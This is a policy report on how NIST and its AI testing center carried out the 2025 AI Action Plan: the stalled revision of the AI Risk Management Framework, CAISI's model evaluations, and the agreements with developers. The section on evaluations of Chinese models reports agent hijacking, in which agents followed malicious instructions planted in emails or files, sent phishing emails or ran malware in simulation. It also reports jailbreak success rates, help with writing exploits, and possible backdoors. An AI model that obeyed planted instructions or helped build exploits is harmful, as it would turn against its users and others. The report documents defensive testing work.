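# What America's AI Action Plan asked of NIST and CAISI, and how Congress responded

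## What did the plan tell NIST and CAISI to do?

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends over 90 actions to federal agencies, grouped into three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The Trump administration released it on July 23, 2025, six months after President Trump signed an executive order calling for such a plan. Many of the actions fall to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and voluntary standards, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit inside NIST that tests advanced AI models. One of these actions is for NIST to remove three subjects from its main guidance on AI risk. Most of the others concern testing AI systems and keeping them secure.

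### NIST, its framework and its testing center

NIST develops ways to measure things and helps industry agree on standards, but it is not a regulator, and companies can adopt or ignore those standards. Congress asked for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023. A company can disregard the framework without breaking federal law. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a January 2026 hearing, described the AI RMF as a voluntary aid for organizations that have to manage the risks of AI.

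The framework divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers an organization's policies and lines of responsibility. "Map" means identifying where a system will run, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing for those risks and tracking them, and "manage" means deciding which ones to act on, then acting. NIST explains in the online version that govern applies at every stage, while an organization can apply the other three to a particular system at a particular point in its life. A hospital, for instance, might keep one set of rules about who may approve AI tools and repeat the other three functions for each tool it buys.

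NIST also lists the traits of a trustworthy AI system. Such a system is valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job accurately and consistently. It is also safe, protects privacy, can withstand attacks and recover from them, and treats people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check. Finally, it is transparent enough for people to understand its output and hold someone accountable for it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other traits, and accountability and transparency as related to all of them. The attention to bias came partly from Congress. NIST's list of its duties under the 2020 Act includes supporting standards and guidelines for checking AI training data and applications for bias.

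The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it, complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security," FedScoop reported. The center stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) announced that month, and continued to evaluate models.

The third name came from a government-wide change in terminology. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence," or SI, the preferred federal term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). NIST's official web page for the center is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and Reuters was using that name by October 12, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The framework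 has so far kept its title, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on September 30, 2026, still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework." CAISI is the name used in the plan and in most of the documents about it.

Much of what the White House asked of CAISI in July 2025 was already its job. In June Lutnick had told the center to run unclassified evaluations of AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to assess American and adversary systems, and to sign voluntary agreements with AI companies. NIST noted in December 2025 that companies take part by choice, including in pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its public release.

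### Three subjects to delete

The instruction on the AI RMF is a single bullet in the first pillar, in a section titled "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values." The White House wants the Commerce Department, through NIST, to revise the framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change." A footnote cites only version 1.0. Neither the bullet nor the footnote mentions the Generative AI Profile, the companion document that NIST published in July 2024 for models that produce text, images and other content.

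The White House's reason is that AI will shape education, work and the media, so developers should build it with free expression in mind and the government should not get in the way. It also says that the AI the government buys should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas." Both points are about how models behave, while the AI RMF is advice to organizations about process. The White House does not explain how mentioning climate change in that advice would limit anyone's speech, or why it picked these three subjects.

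One possible argument is that a developer following the framework may treat misinformation or unequal treatment as a risk, and may train or filter its models to reduce it. Deleting the references would remove one federal encouragement to do so. This argument works reasonably well for misinformation and for diversity, equity and inclusion, but it is harder to apply to climate change. The only hint about that subject is in the introduction, where the White House promises to reject "radical climate dogma," but that passage is about data centers and the energy to run them.

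The two neighboring bullets fit the section's heading more closely. In one, the White House tells agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are objective and free of top-down ideological bias. In the other, it assigns CAISI to check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions.

The White House also did not ask NIST to withdraw the framework. A page later, the plan attributes slow adoption of AI in sectors such as health care partly to "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards," and the AI RMF offers that kind of guidance.

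### The other tasks

The table lists the main tasks for NIST and CAISI, with the AI RMF revision first for comparison. A "firm" verb tells the agency to do something, while a "soft" verb lets the agency decide whether to do it.

| Task | Who leads | Firm or soft verb |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the three subjects from the AI RMF | NIST | Firm: "revise" |
| Test frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers | CAISI, with agencies expert in weapons and cyber risks | Firm: "evaluate" |
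| Examine adversaries' AI systems for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence | CAISI, with national security agencies | Firm: "evaluate and assess" |
| Keep up a set of national security tests | CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions | Firm: "build, maintain"; soft on updates: "as necessary" |
| Test Chinese frontier models for party talking points and censorship | CAISI | Firm on the research: "conduct"; soft on release: "as appropriate, publish" |
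| Advance the science of AI measurement | NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies | Firm but open-ended: "support" |
| Give federal agencies guidelines for running their own AI evaluations | NIST, including CAISI | Firm: "publish" |
| Hold meetings on evaluation for agencies and researchers | CAISI | Firm: "convene" |
| Write security standards for high-security AI data centers | The Defense Department, intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI | Firm: "create" |
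| Turn a deepfake evaluation program into a guideline and a voluntary forensic benchmark | NIST | Soft: "consider developing" |
| Bring AI into the standards and tools of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI, with industry | Firm: "partner" |
| Bring together the NIST AI Consortium to work on measurement | Commerce Department | Firm: "convene" |
| Start efforts in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture to set AI standards and measure productivity | NIST | Firm: "launch" |

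A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The White House argues that American ones should be tested because the United States is ahead, so any dangers found in its models will probably appear in rivals' models soon afterwards. It is concerned about cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI is to do this testing in partnership with the developers, which suits a center with voluntary agreements but also makes the testing depend on the companies' cooperation.

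The concern about foreign systems is that American businesses and infrastructure operators might use a model that contains a backdoor, meaning a hidden behavior set off by a trigger, or that carries a foreign government's influence. In the same bullet, the plan asks CAISI to compare American and adversary capabilities, track the adoption of foreign AI and assess international competition. This work is closer to intelligence analysis than to writing standards. The test for party talking points is a separate task in a different pillar, and CAISI can complete it without publishing anything.

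The evaluation guidelines are for agencies that want to test AI against their own missions and existing law. The White House also says that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. The suggestion is modest, but it would give NIST's voluntary methods some weight in regulated industries.

Under the White House plan, data centers that run AI on military and intelligence data must withstand the most capable state attackers. The incident response task covers the response to failures, including equipment such as "fly-away kits," the portable gear that a response team takes to the site.

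Two of the tasks build on existing NIST projects. NIST discussed the deepfake program, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, in a January 2025 paper, and the White House wants the program to help courts deal with fabricated evidence. NIST launched the consortium under Biden in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with about 200 industry partners, and later renamed and redirected it to fit the plan, as The National (2026) reported.

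In slides dated March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) said it was "directly named in over 25 actions." This is consistent with the plan's text, in which 26 bullets name NIST or CAISI. That total includes the bullet on national security tests twice, because it appears word for word in the sections on frontier models and biosecurity. Seventeen of the 26 name CAISI, which matches NIST's December 2025 statement that the center had received "seventeen taskings."

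The workload is less even than the totals make it look, because CAISI only assists or advises in several of the 17 bullets. The Defense Department's research agency leads a program on AI interpretability (the study of why a model produces a given output), with CAISI as a collaborator. The Department of Homeland Security leads a new center for sharing information about AI security threats. Another bullet lists CAISI among several offices that federal security officers are to consult when they respond to a cyber incident.

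### What force the plan has

The plan is a set of recommendations, neither a law nor an executive order. Each list of tasks is headed "Recommended Policy Actions." The three officials who signed the introduction, including Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), describe the contents as policy recommendations that the administration can deliver. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025), called them "nonbinding policy goals."

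The plan gives NIST and CAISI no money for their tasks, so any new money would have to come from Congress. It also sets no due dates, and the only schedule is for CAISI's meetings on evaluation, "at least twice per year." NIST had therefore missed no deadline when it still listed a revised AI RMF under future work in March 2026, eight months after the plan came out.

The administration has sometimes chosen a stronger form than a recommendation for its AI policy. It issued three executive orders on the same day as the plan. One of them, on "woke AI," turned the recommendation about buying objective language models into a presidential directive. The other two dealt with AI exports and data center permits, and none of the three, as the House Science Committee summarized them, touched the AI RMF. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June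 2, 2026, gives the Treasury secretary and other officials 60 days to act on the secure deployment of frontier models and has them consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director.

Still, NIST treats the recommendations as instructions. It wrote in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* that the president had "tasked" CAISI with helping to protect American developers from security risks. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it reported that it had renegotiated earlier agreements with companies to reflect CAISI's "directives" from the commerce secretary and the plan. This is to be expected, since NIST belongs to a department whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure, and OSTP oversees the plan's implementation. The House Science Committee wrote more gently that the plan "encourages" NIST to revise the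 AI RMF, but an agency in NIST's position has little room to decline.

The plan does not require companies to do anything, and a later president could drop it without asking Congress. It also cannot change a statute. The White House can have NIST rewrite the AI RMF, but NIST's duties to produce a framework and to support tests for bias come from the 2020 Act, and only Congress can repeal them.

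## What has happened to the AI Risk Management Framework?

In late August 2026, thirteen months after the plan came out, NIST's website still described a revised framework as "in progress." Version 1.0 barely names the three subjects the White House wants removed. How much NIST has to change therefore depends on whether it removes only the words or also the guidance on bias, false content and environmental costs.

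### What there is to remove

Outside its figures, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) does not contain the words "misinformation," "disinformation" or "climate." The phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion" occurs twice, each time followed by "and accessibility." CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not mention misinformation in the week the AI Action Plan was released.

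One of the two instances is in the title of the category GOVERN 3, where NIST asks organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks. The other is in an appendix, which includes experts in those subjects in a long list of people who might help design an AI system, along with data scientists, lawyers and product managers.

Related ideas are much more common. Under GOVERN 3.1, a team with diverse demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds should inform decisions about AI risk. MAP 1.2 asks for demographic diversity among the people who work out where and how a system will run. MEASURE 2.11 asks organizations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. In the executive summary, NIST warns that AI without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes for individuals and communities."

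The executive summary likewise includes the environment and the planet among the things that AI can harm. Under MEASURE 2.12, organizations should assess the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing models, and two other passages mention that heavy computing can harm the environment. None of these passages mentions greenhouse gases or global warming.

The framework has even less on false content. NIST wants AI systems to be accurate and reliable, but it wrote version 1.0 before generative AI was in wide use. That version mentions the risks of generative AI only as something earlier guidance could not deal with.

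### Does the instruction reach the Generative AI Profile?

The Generative AI Profile, published eighteen months later, has far more on false content. Its main text contains "misinformation" six times, counting one hyphenated instance, and "disinformation" eight times. "Information integrity" is one of the Profile's 12 named risks. NIST defines misinformation as false or misleading content that someone produces or spreads unintentionally, and disinformation as the deliberate kind. As an example of the damage, NIST cites a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that went viral and briefly pushed down the stock market.

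The Profile also names environmental impacts as a risk, again without using the word "climate." NIST cites an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between New York and San Francisco. It suggests that organizations measure energy and water use and check whether their carbon offset programs work. The Profile does not use the phrase "diversity, equity, and inclusion," but it lists harmful bias as another of the 12 risks. NIST reports that image models asked for pictures of CEOs, doctors, lawyers and judges underrepresented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities.

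Read literally, the White House instruction does not cover any of this, because it names the framework and cites version 1.0. NIST has so far read it the same way, and the notice on its AI resource site describes the task as revising "the NIST AI RMF (1.0)."

There are still reasons to expect changes to the Profile. Version 1.0 of the framework contains no references to misinformation for NIST to remove, so the White House either had the Profile in mind or didn't check the framework first. The two documents are also closely connected. The Profile's full title begins with the framework's name, and its suggested actions are grouped under items copied from the framework. If NIST deleted MEASURE 2.11 from the framework, the Profile would still list five suggested actions under an item that no longer existed.

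Under NIST's numbering rules, a minor revision of the framework would be version 1.1 and a major revision would be version 2.0. The first number identifies the generation of the framework "and its companion documents," so version 2.0 would imply new companion documents as well, while version 1.1 could leave the Profile unchanged.

### A literal and a broad reading

Under a literal reading of the instruction, NIST would delete only the words that the White House named, while under a broad reading it would also delete the concerns behind them. The table applies both readings to two items from the framework and one from the Profile, assuming that the instruction applies to the Profile.

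| Passage | Literal reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3, which makes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" a priority | "Workforce accessibility processes" remain a priority, and GOVERN 3.1 still asks for a diverse team | NIST drops the title and GOVERN 3.1, leaving only GOVERN 3.2, on the roles of people who work with or oversee AI |
| MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact and sustainability | No change, because the item does not mention climate change | NIST drops the item |
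| A suggested action in the Profile: identify harms "such as misinformation or disinformation, deepfakes" and tampered content | Disinformation, deepfakes and tampered content remain | NIST drops the action, along with the other guidance on information integrity |

The edits the Action Plan literally asks for would be quick to make and would hardly change what a company does. For example, a company that tests its hiring software for bias would still find the same advice in the same part of the framework.

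A broad reading would matter, but it is hard to say where it should stop. The framework's definition of a safe system, which NIST took from an international standard, includes not endangering the environment. That covers the danger of an AI system mishandling a chemical plant, which is unrelated to climate policy. In the Profile, NIST treats "confabulation," a model's confident false statements, as a separate risk from information integrity. One of its examples is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The White House says it wants truthful AI, so it would presumably want to keep that warning.

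Some broad deletions would also conflict with NIST's other duties. Much of the Profile's guidance on information integrity covers tracing where content came from and detecting synthetic media, and the plan itself asks NIST to consider turning its deepfake evaluation program into a guideline. Removing all guidance on bias would be hard to reconcile with NIST's duties under the 2020 Act.

NIST could also compromise by dropping GOVERN 3 but keeping some tests for bias. It distinguishes systemic bias, human-cognitive bias, and computational and statistical bias. The computational kind often comes from unrepresentative samples, which makes it an ordinary technical error. NIST could keep tests for this kind of error under the heading of accuracy, where it already suggests that developers might break down results for different segments of the data.

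### The revision so far

The first dated sign of the revision among NIST's recent documents is a set of slides the agency prepared for its outside advisory committee, dated March 27, 2026. The final list of upcoming work includes a "Revised NIST AI RMF" among products meant "to advance Administration priorities in high-priority domains." NIST gave no date for the revision, though the same slides schedule the deepfake program's first set of tools and data for September 2026.

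NIST kept working from version 1.0 in the meantime. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile adapts the framework's functions to a particular setting, and version 1.0, from 2023, was the only framework published. At the end of September, NIST's website still listed the concept note under the AI RMF. NIST apparently did not think new guidance had to wait for the revision.

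By August 11, the resource site carried the notice that a revised version was in progress. Below it, NIST repeated the White House's instruction and warned that the pages might change as new versions became available. The notice mentions no draft, comment period or release date, and its wording was the same on August 24. The site still reproduced the 2023 executive summary on August 11, including the sentences on inequitable outcomes and the planet.

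That is NIST's latest known statement on the revision as of early December 2026. Some vendors' blogs describe a published version "1.1" or "2.0," but they are not good evidence without a document from NIST. In late August, NIST still treated 1.0 as the current version.

The delay is a little surprising. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in the plan and found that, by August 27, the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented another 54. Progress was clearest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. Revising the AI RMF is that kind of task because it needs no construction, foreign partner or new law.

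There is too little public information to tell why NIST has not finished revising the framework. It could have finished long ago if it meant only to delete a few words. NIST may be planning a larger rewrite, which would fit the ambitious description in the March slides, or it may have put the evaluation and security tasks first.

Before publishing version 1.0 of the framework, NIST issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. In an appendix, NIST says that the framework should be "consensus-driven" and updated through an open process in which all stakeholders can contribute. It also planned a formal review with the AI community by 2028. A small correction might not need all of these steps, but deleting whole items without a public draft would depart from NIST's rules.

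### The case for the deletions

The White House's main argument is that the federal government should not push AI developers toward a political view. President Trump made this case at more length in his order on "woke AI," where he described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that puts preferred outcomes ahead of truth. One of his examples was an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers. He also listed unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that this ideology brings into AI. If NIST used that definition for its revision, the framework's passages on systemic and human-cognitive bias would be at risk, as well as the title of GOVERN 3.

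The neutrality argument is fairly strong when applied to GOVERN 3, which asks for a diverse team. Americans disagree about whether employers should consider demographics when forming teams, and here a federal agency recommends that they do. NIST says that diverse teams share ideas and assumptions more openly, but it cites no research alongside the claim. An organization could get some of the same benefit by consulting a wide range of users and outside experts, which the framework recommends elsewhere.

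It is much weaker for MEASURE 2.11. A bank can check whether its credit model makes more mistakes for one group than for another without taking a position on what a fair society looks like. NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. The image model described in the president's order arguably supports more testing of this kind, since a developer that compared the model's output with the historical record would have found the problem.

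The framework makes no claim about climate change, contested or otherwise, that would need to be removed for the sake of neutrality. MEASURE 2.12 calls for an assessment of costs, which a company that pays for electricity and water has reasons to want whatever it thinks about global warming.

### The case against the deletions

NIST argued for this guidance in the two documents. In the framework, it argues that bias can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate, and that AI can increase the speed and scale of bias. If that is right, organizations can't rely on good intentions to prevent bias and have to test for it. NIST adds that a system with balanced predictions may still be unfair because people with disabilities may be unable to use it.

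The Profile also says that a model may perform worse in languages other than English or in certain dialects, and that organizations may wrongly assume it works equally well for everyone. The groups it serves badly could then be worse off than if nobody had used AI.

A broad revision would remove the prompts to look for such problems and the Profile's suggestions for how to do it, including specific bias benchmarks and tests with different groups of users. Employers would still be subject to anti-discrimination law whether or not NIST mentions bias, and GOVERN 1.1 already calls for organizations to understand and manage their legal requirements. Large companies with their own specialists would probably keep testing. Smaller organizations would lose more, because they are more likely to rely on free federal guidance to decide what to check.

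Deleting the material on false content would be a bigger loss in the Profile than in the framework, which has little of it. NIST is concerned that misinformation and disinformation can erode public trust in true evidence. The free speech objection is that someone has to decide what counts as misinformation, and a developer may get it wrong or suppress a legitimate opinion. That objection is reasonable for filtering a model's answers, but it applies less to labeling synthetic images or recording where a video came from, because neither requires judging whether an opinion is true.

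Political edits to the framework could also weaken NIST's standing as a neutral body. Companies adopt its guidance voluntarily, partly because they expect it to come from technical work and open consultation. If one administration can remove subjects it dislikes, the next can restore them, and companies may decide the framework is not worth building on.

Politicians have directed this work before. Congress asked for the framework, and NIST wrote the Profile because President Biden ordered a companion document on generative AI. In both cases, politicians chose the task and NIST worked out much of the content through public consultation, but this time the White House has specified which subjects NIST must remove. NIST would probably do little damage to its reputation by deleting two phrases, and more by removing the tests for bias without explaining why on technical grounds.

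### What depends on the wording

Although the framework is voluntary, some state laws give it legal weight, so a change at NIST can affect state law. Colorado's AI law, as originally passed in 2024, required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to have a risk management program that was reasonable in light of the latest version of the AI RMF or a comparable framework. The law, which Colorado lawmakers have since revisited, was meant to prevent discrimination by algorithms. Under a broad revision of the AI RMF, it would have directed companies to federal guidance that no longer included testing for such discrimination.

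Texas's 2025 AI law refers to the Profile instead. It gives a company a defense if the company discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. So if NIST decides that the instruction covers the Profile, it could change what a company in Texas has to do to qualify for that defense, without a vote in the Texas legislature.

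Because both laws accept alternatives, companies could turn to an international standard if they found a revised NIST document too thin. They could also keep using version 1.0 internally. But a company that relies on the "latest" or "most recent" version for legal protection would have to compare the new text with its existing program.

Organizations that follow the framework may use labels such as MEASURE 2.11 in their policies and audit records, and NIST builds the Profile's action codes from the same numbers. If NIST deleted an item and renumbered the rest, those references would point to the wrong guidance and need correcting. NIST could avoid this by leaving the number vacant, or by rewriting the item instead of deleting it.

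## What has been done with the evaluation and security tasks?

NIST and CAISI moved faster on testing than on the AI RMF. CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models ten weeks after the AI Action Plan came out, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, few of them public. Its position weakened that summer. The White House gave national security agencies the main role in a new testing framework, CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing model assessments, and its second director of the year resigned.

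### Evaluations of Chinese models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on September 30, 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI ran them on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of scored tasks, including public ones and others it had built with universities and federal agencies. The best American model outperformed V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 at 35% lower cost on average.

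The gap was wider in the security tests. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may find malicious instructions in an email or file and follow them instead of the user's. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to do this than agents running on the American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware in a simulation. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

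CAISI measures a model's agreement with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives by asking it questions from a fixed dataset and checking the answers for party talking points. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of those talking points that the model agrees with. In the September 2025 report, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models, though the ratio alone doesn't give the rate for either group.

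In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% in English, with very low scores in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its dataset since the DeepSeek report, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. The difference between languages matters for the plan's concern about foreign influence because an American company using the model in English would see much less of the party's views than a user writing in Chinese.

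Commerce Secretary Lutnick took the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates." The finding on cost, at least, did not hold for a later DeepSeek model. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and compared its cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for ability and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

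CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, using a method it adapted from exam scoring. The method assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public.

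The next evaluations focused more on cyberattacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model from the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download and run it. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. Its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

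GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) without an openly malicious purpose. It did better on agent security, where none of the public hijacking attacks succeeded. CAISI thought it was probably more robust to these attacks than other open-weight models, so the DeepSeek findings were no longer a good guide to every Chinese model. Any such test can establish only so much, because people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

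CAISI tested the next Moonshot model with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, which made it easier to attack than a well-protected real one. UK AISI and CAISI published the results on July 23, 2026, days before Moonshot planned to release the model for download.

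On September 17, 2026, CAISI published an assessment rating GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper, by Anthropic researchers, also reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in that result because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI had already found that both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would help with exploit development.

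### National security testing and the company agreements

CAISI has responded to the national security tasks mainly through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). CAISI chairs it, and the other members in March 2026 were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's slides from that month, CAISI coordinates the agencies and tests models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The members contribute expertise that a measurement agency lacks, and the results go to national security officials.

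The taskforce can test foreign open-weight models without anyone's permission, but CAISI needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased American models. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed agreements in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both, and on May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as MeriTalk reported. The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release.

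Under agreements of this type, CAISI gets privileged access to models and confidentially shares its results with the developer, so that the developer can improve its safeguards. Developers also waive their terms of service, which CAISI's staff could otherwise violate by trying to jailbreak a model.

The companies take part voluntarily, but under some pressure. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the leading labs were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid harsher measures.

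Such access makes CAISI's public reports more informative. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards turned off, to measure their full capabilities. Mythos Preview scored 57% on an exploit development benchmark, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. An ordinary customer could not have made that comparison, because the public versions of the American models keep those safeguards on.

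When CAISI announced the May 2026 agreements, it had completed over 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Few have led to public reports. All the model evaluations that NIST lists among the center's publications since the plan came out are of Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. Keeping results confidential is reasonable in exchange for early access, since a company would hesitate to share a model if CAISI might publish its weaknesses before the company could fix them. But outsiders then cannot check whether the tests find serious problems or whether developers fix them.

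### The remaining tasks

The other work has mostly produced drafts, workshops and plans. Work on incident response has progressed further than most. On May 14, 2026, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on how to handle AI incidents, including attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of November 2, announced a report on the findings. NIST identified several areas for future work, including updating its general guide on responding to cyber incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

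NIST also started a program called AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), the program will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. Developers have never had this data, so their models cannot have learned the test answers from it.

| Task | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Evaluation guidelines | Comments on draft AI 800-2, about automated evaluations, closed on March 31, 2026. A November 2026 draft on measuring "uplift," the extra ability that people gain from using AI, is open for comment until February 22, 2027. |
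| Measurement science | By March 2026 CAISI had published reports on statistics for evaluations and on monitoring AI after release. NIST's new evaluation program followed in July. |
| Data-center security | In March 2026 NIST planned an industry workshop, a review of gaps in existing standards and a baseline standard with stricter add-ons. |
| Deepfake benchmark | In March 2026 NIST planned to release a first kit of tools and data that September. |
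| Incident response | NIST announced its workshop report on November 2, 2026. CAISI published practices for AI developers' incident readiness the same autumn. |
| Meetings on evaluation | NIST scheduled public webinars for March and April 2026, with over 1,000 people registered for each. |
| Standards for particular fields | In March 2026 NIST was designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity, and CAISI's roundtables with OSTP on health care, finance and education were open for registration. |
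| Consortium | It had over 290 member organizations in March 2026, but NIST still listed a "re-envisioned" version as future work. |

The evaluation guidelines, AI 800-2, are the most developed of these products, but they are for evaluators in general, and the White House had asked for guidelines for federal agencies. CAISI addressed that request more directly through an agreement with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation in federal purchasing.

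NIST counts a public webinar series from its Information Technology Laboratory toward the meetings the White House wanted, though the webinars are a looser match for that task. The March session was about international standards.

NIST intended to base its data center standard on its existing cybersecurity guidance and to weigh security against construction time and the effort of running a site. That is a sensible way to write a standard that companies will use, but the stricter add-ons would have to provide most of the protection against a foreign intelligence service.

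### The June 2026 order and the publishing halt

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security that directed agencies to quickly develop cybersecurity standards and ways to evaluate advanced AI. The order also called for a voluntary framework for working with developers of "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers would share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access.

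This overlapped with CAISI's agreements, but the order put other agencies in charge. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), it told national security agencies to create the framework for evaluating risks and a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. The order gave NIST a consulting role, much smaller than the role the plan had given CAISI ten months earlier.

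The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, CBS News (2026) reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much testing the framework leaves to CAISI.

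A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Accounts of that story differ in emphasis. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a pause while the administration carried out the order. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described an instruction to stop reporting on the capabilities of leading models.

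The Journal's headline, which Senator Budd's office (2026) cited in a letter that month, linked the move in general terms to growing national security concerns. The concern is understandable, because a report that ranks models by their ability to build exploits could help an attacker choose one. But it could also help a bank or hospital decide which attacks to prepare for, and attackers can test an open-weight model themselves.

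CAISI resumed publishing less than six weeks after the Journal's story, releasing its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). The Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 assessments followed. CAISI had published three evaluations of Chinese models in the roughly nine months before the reported instruction, and it published another three between mid-July and mid-September. The guidance on incident readiness and the draft on uplift came after that.

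ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, therefore went too far in reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research. The story fits the autumn better than the summer, because NIST's list in early December had no model evaluation newer than that of GLM-5.3. That gap was eleven weeks, but CAISI had gone longer between evaluations before the order.

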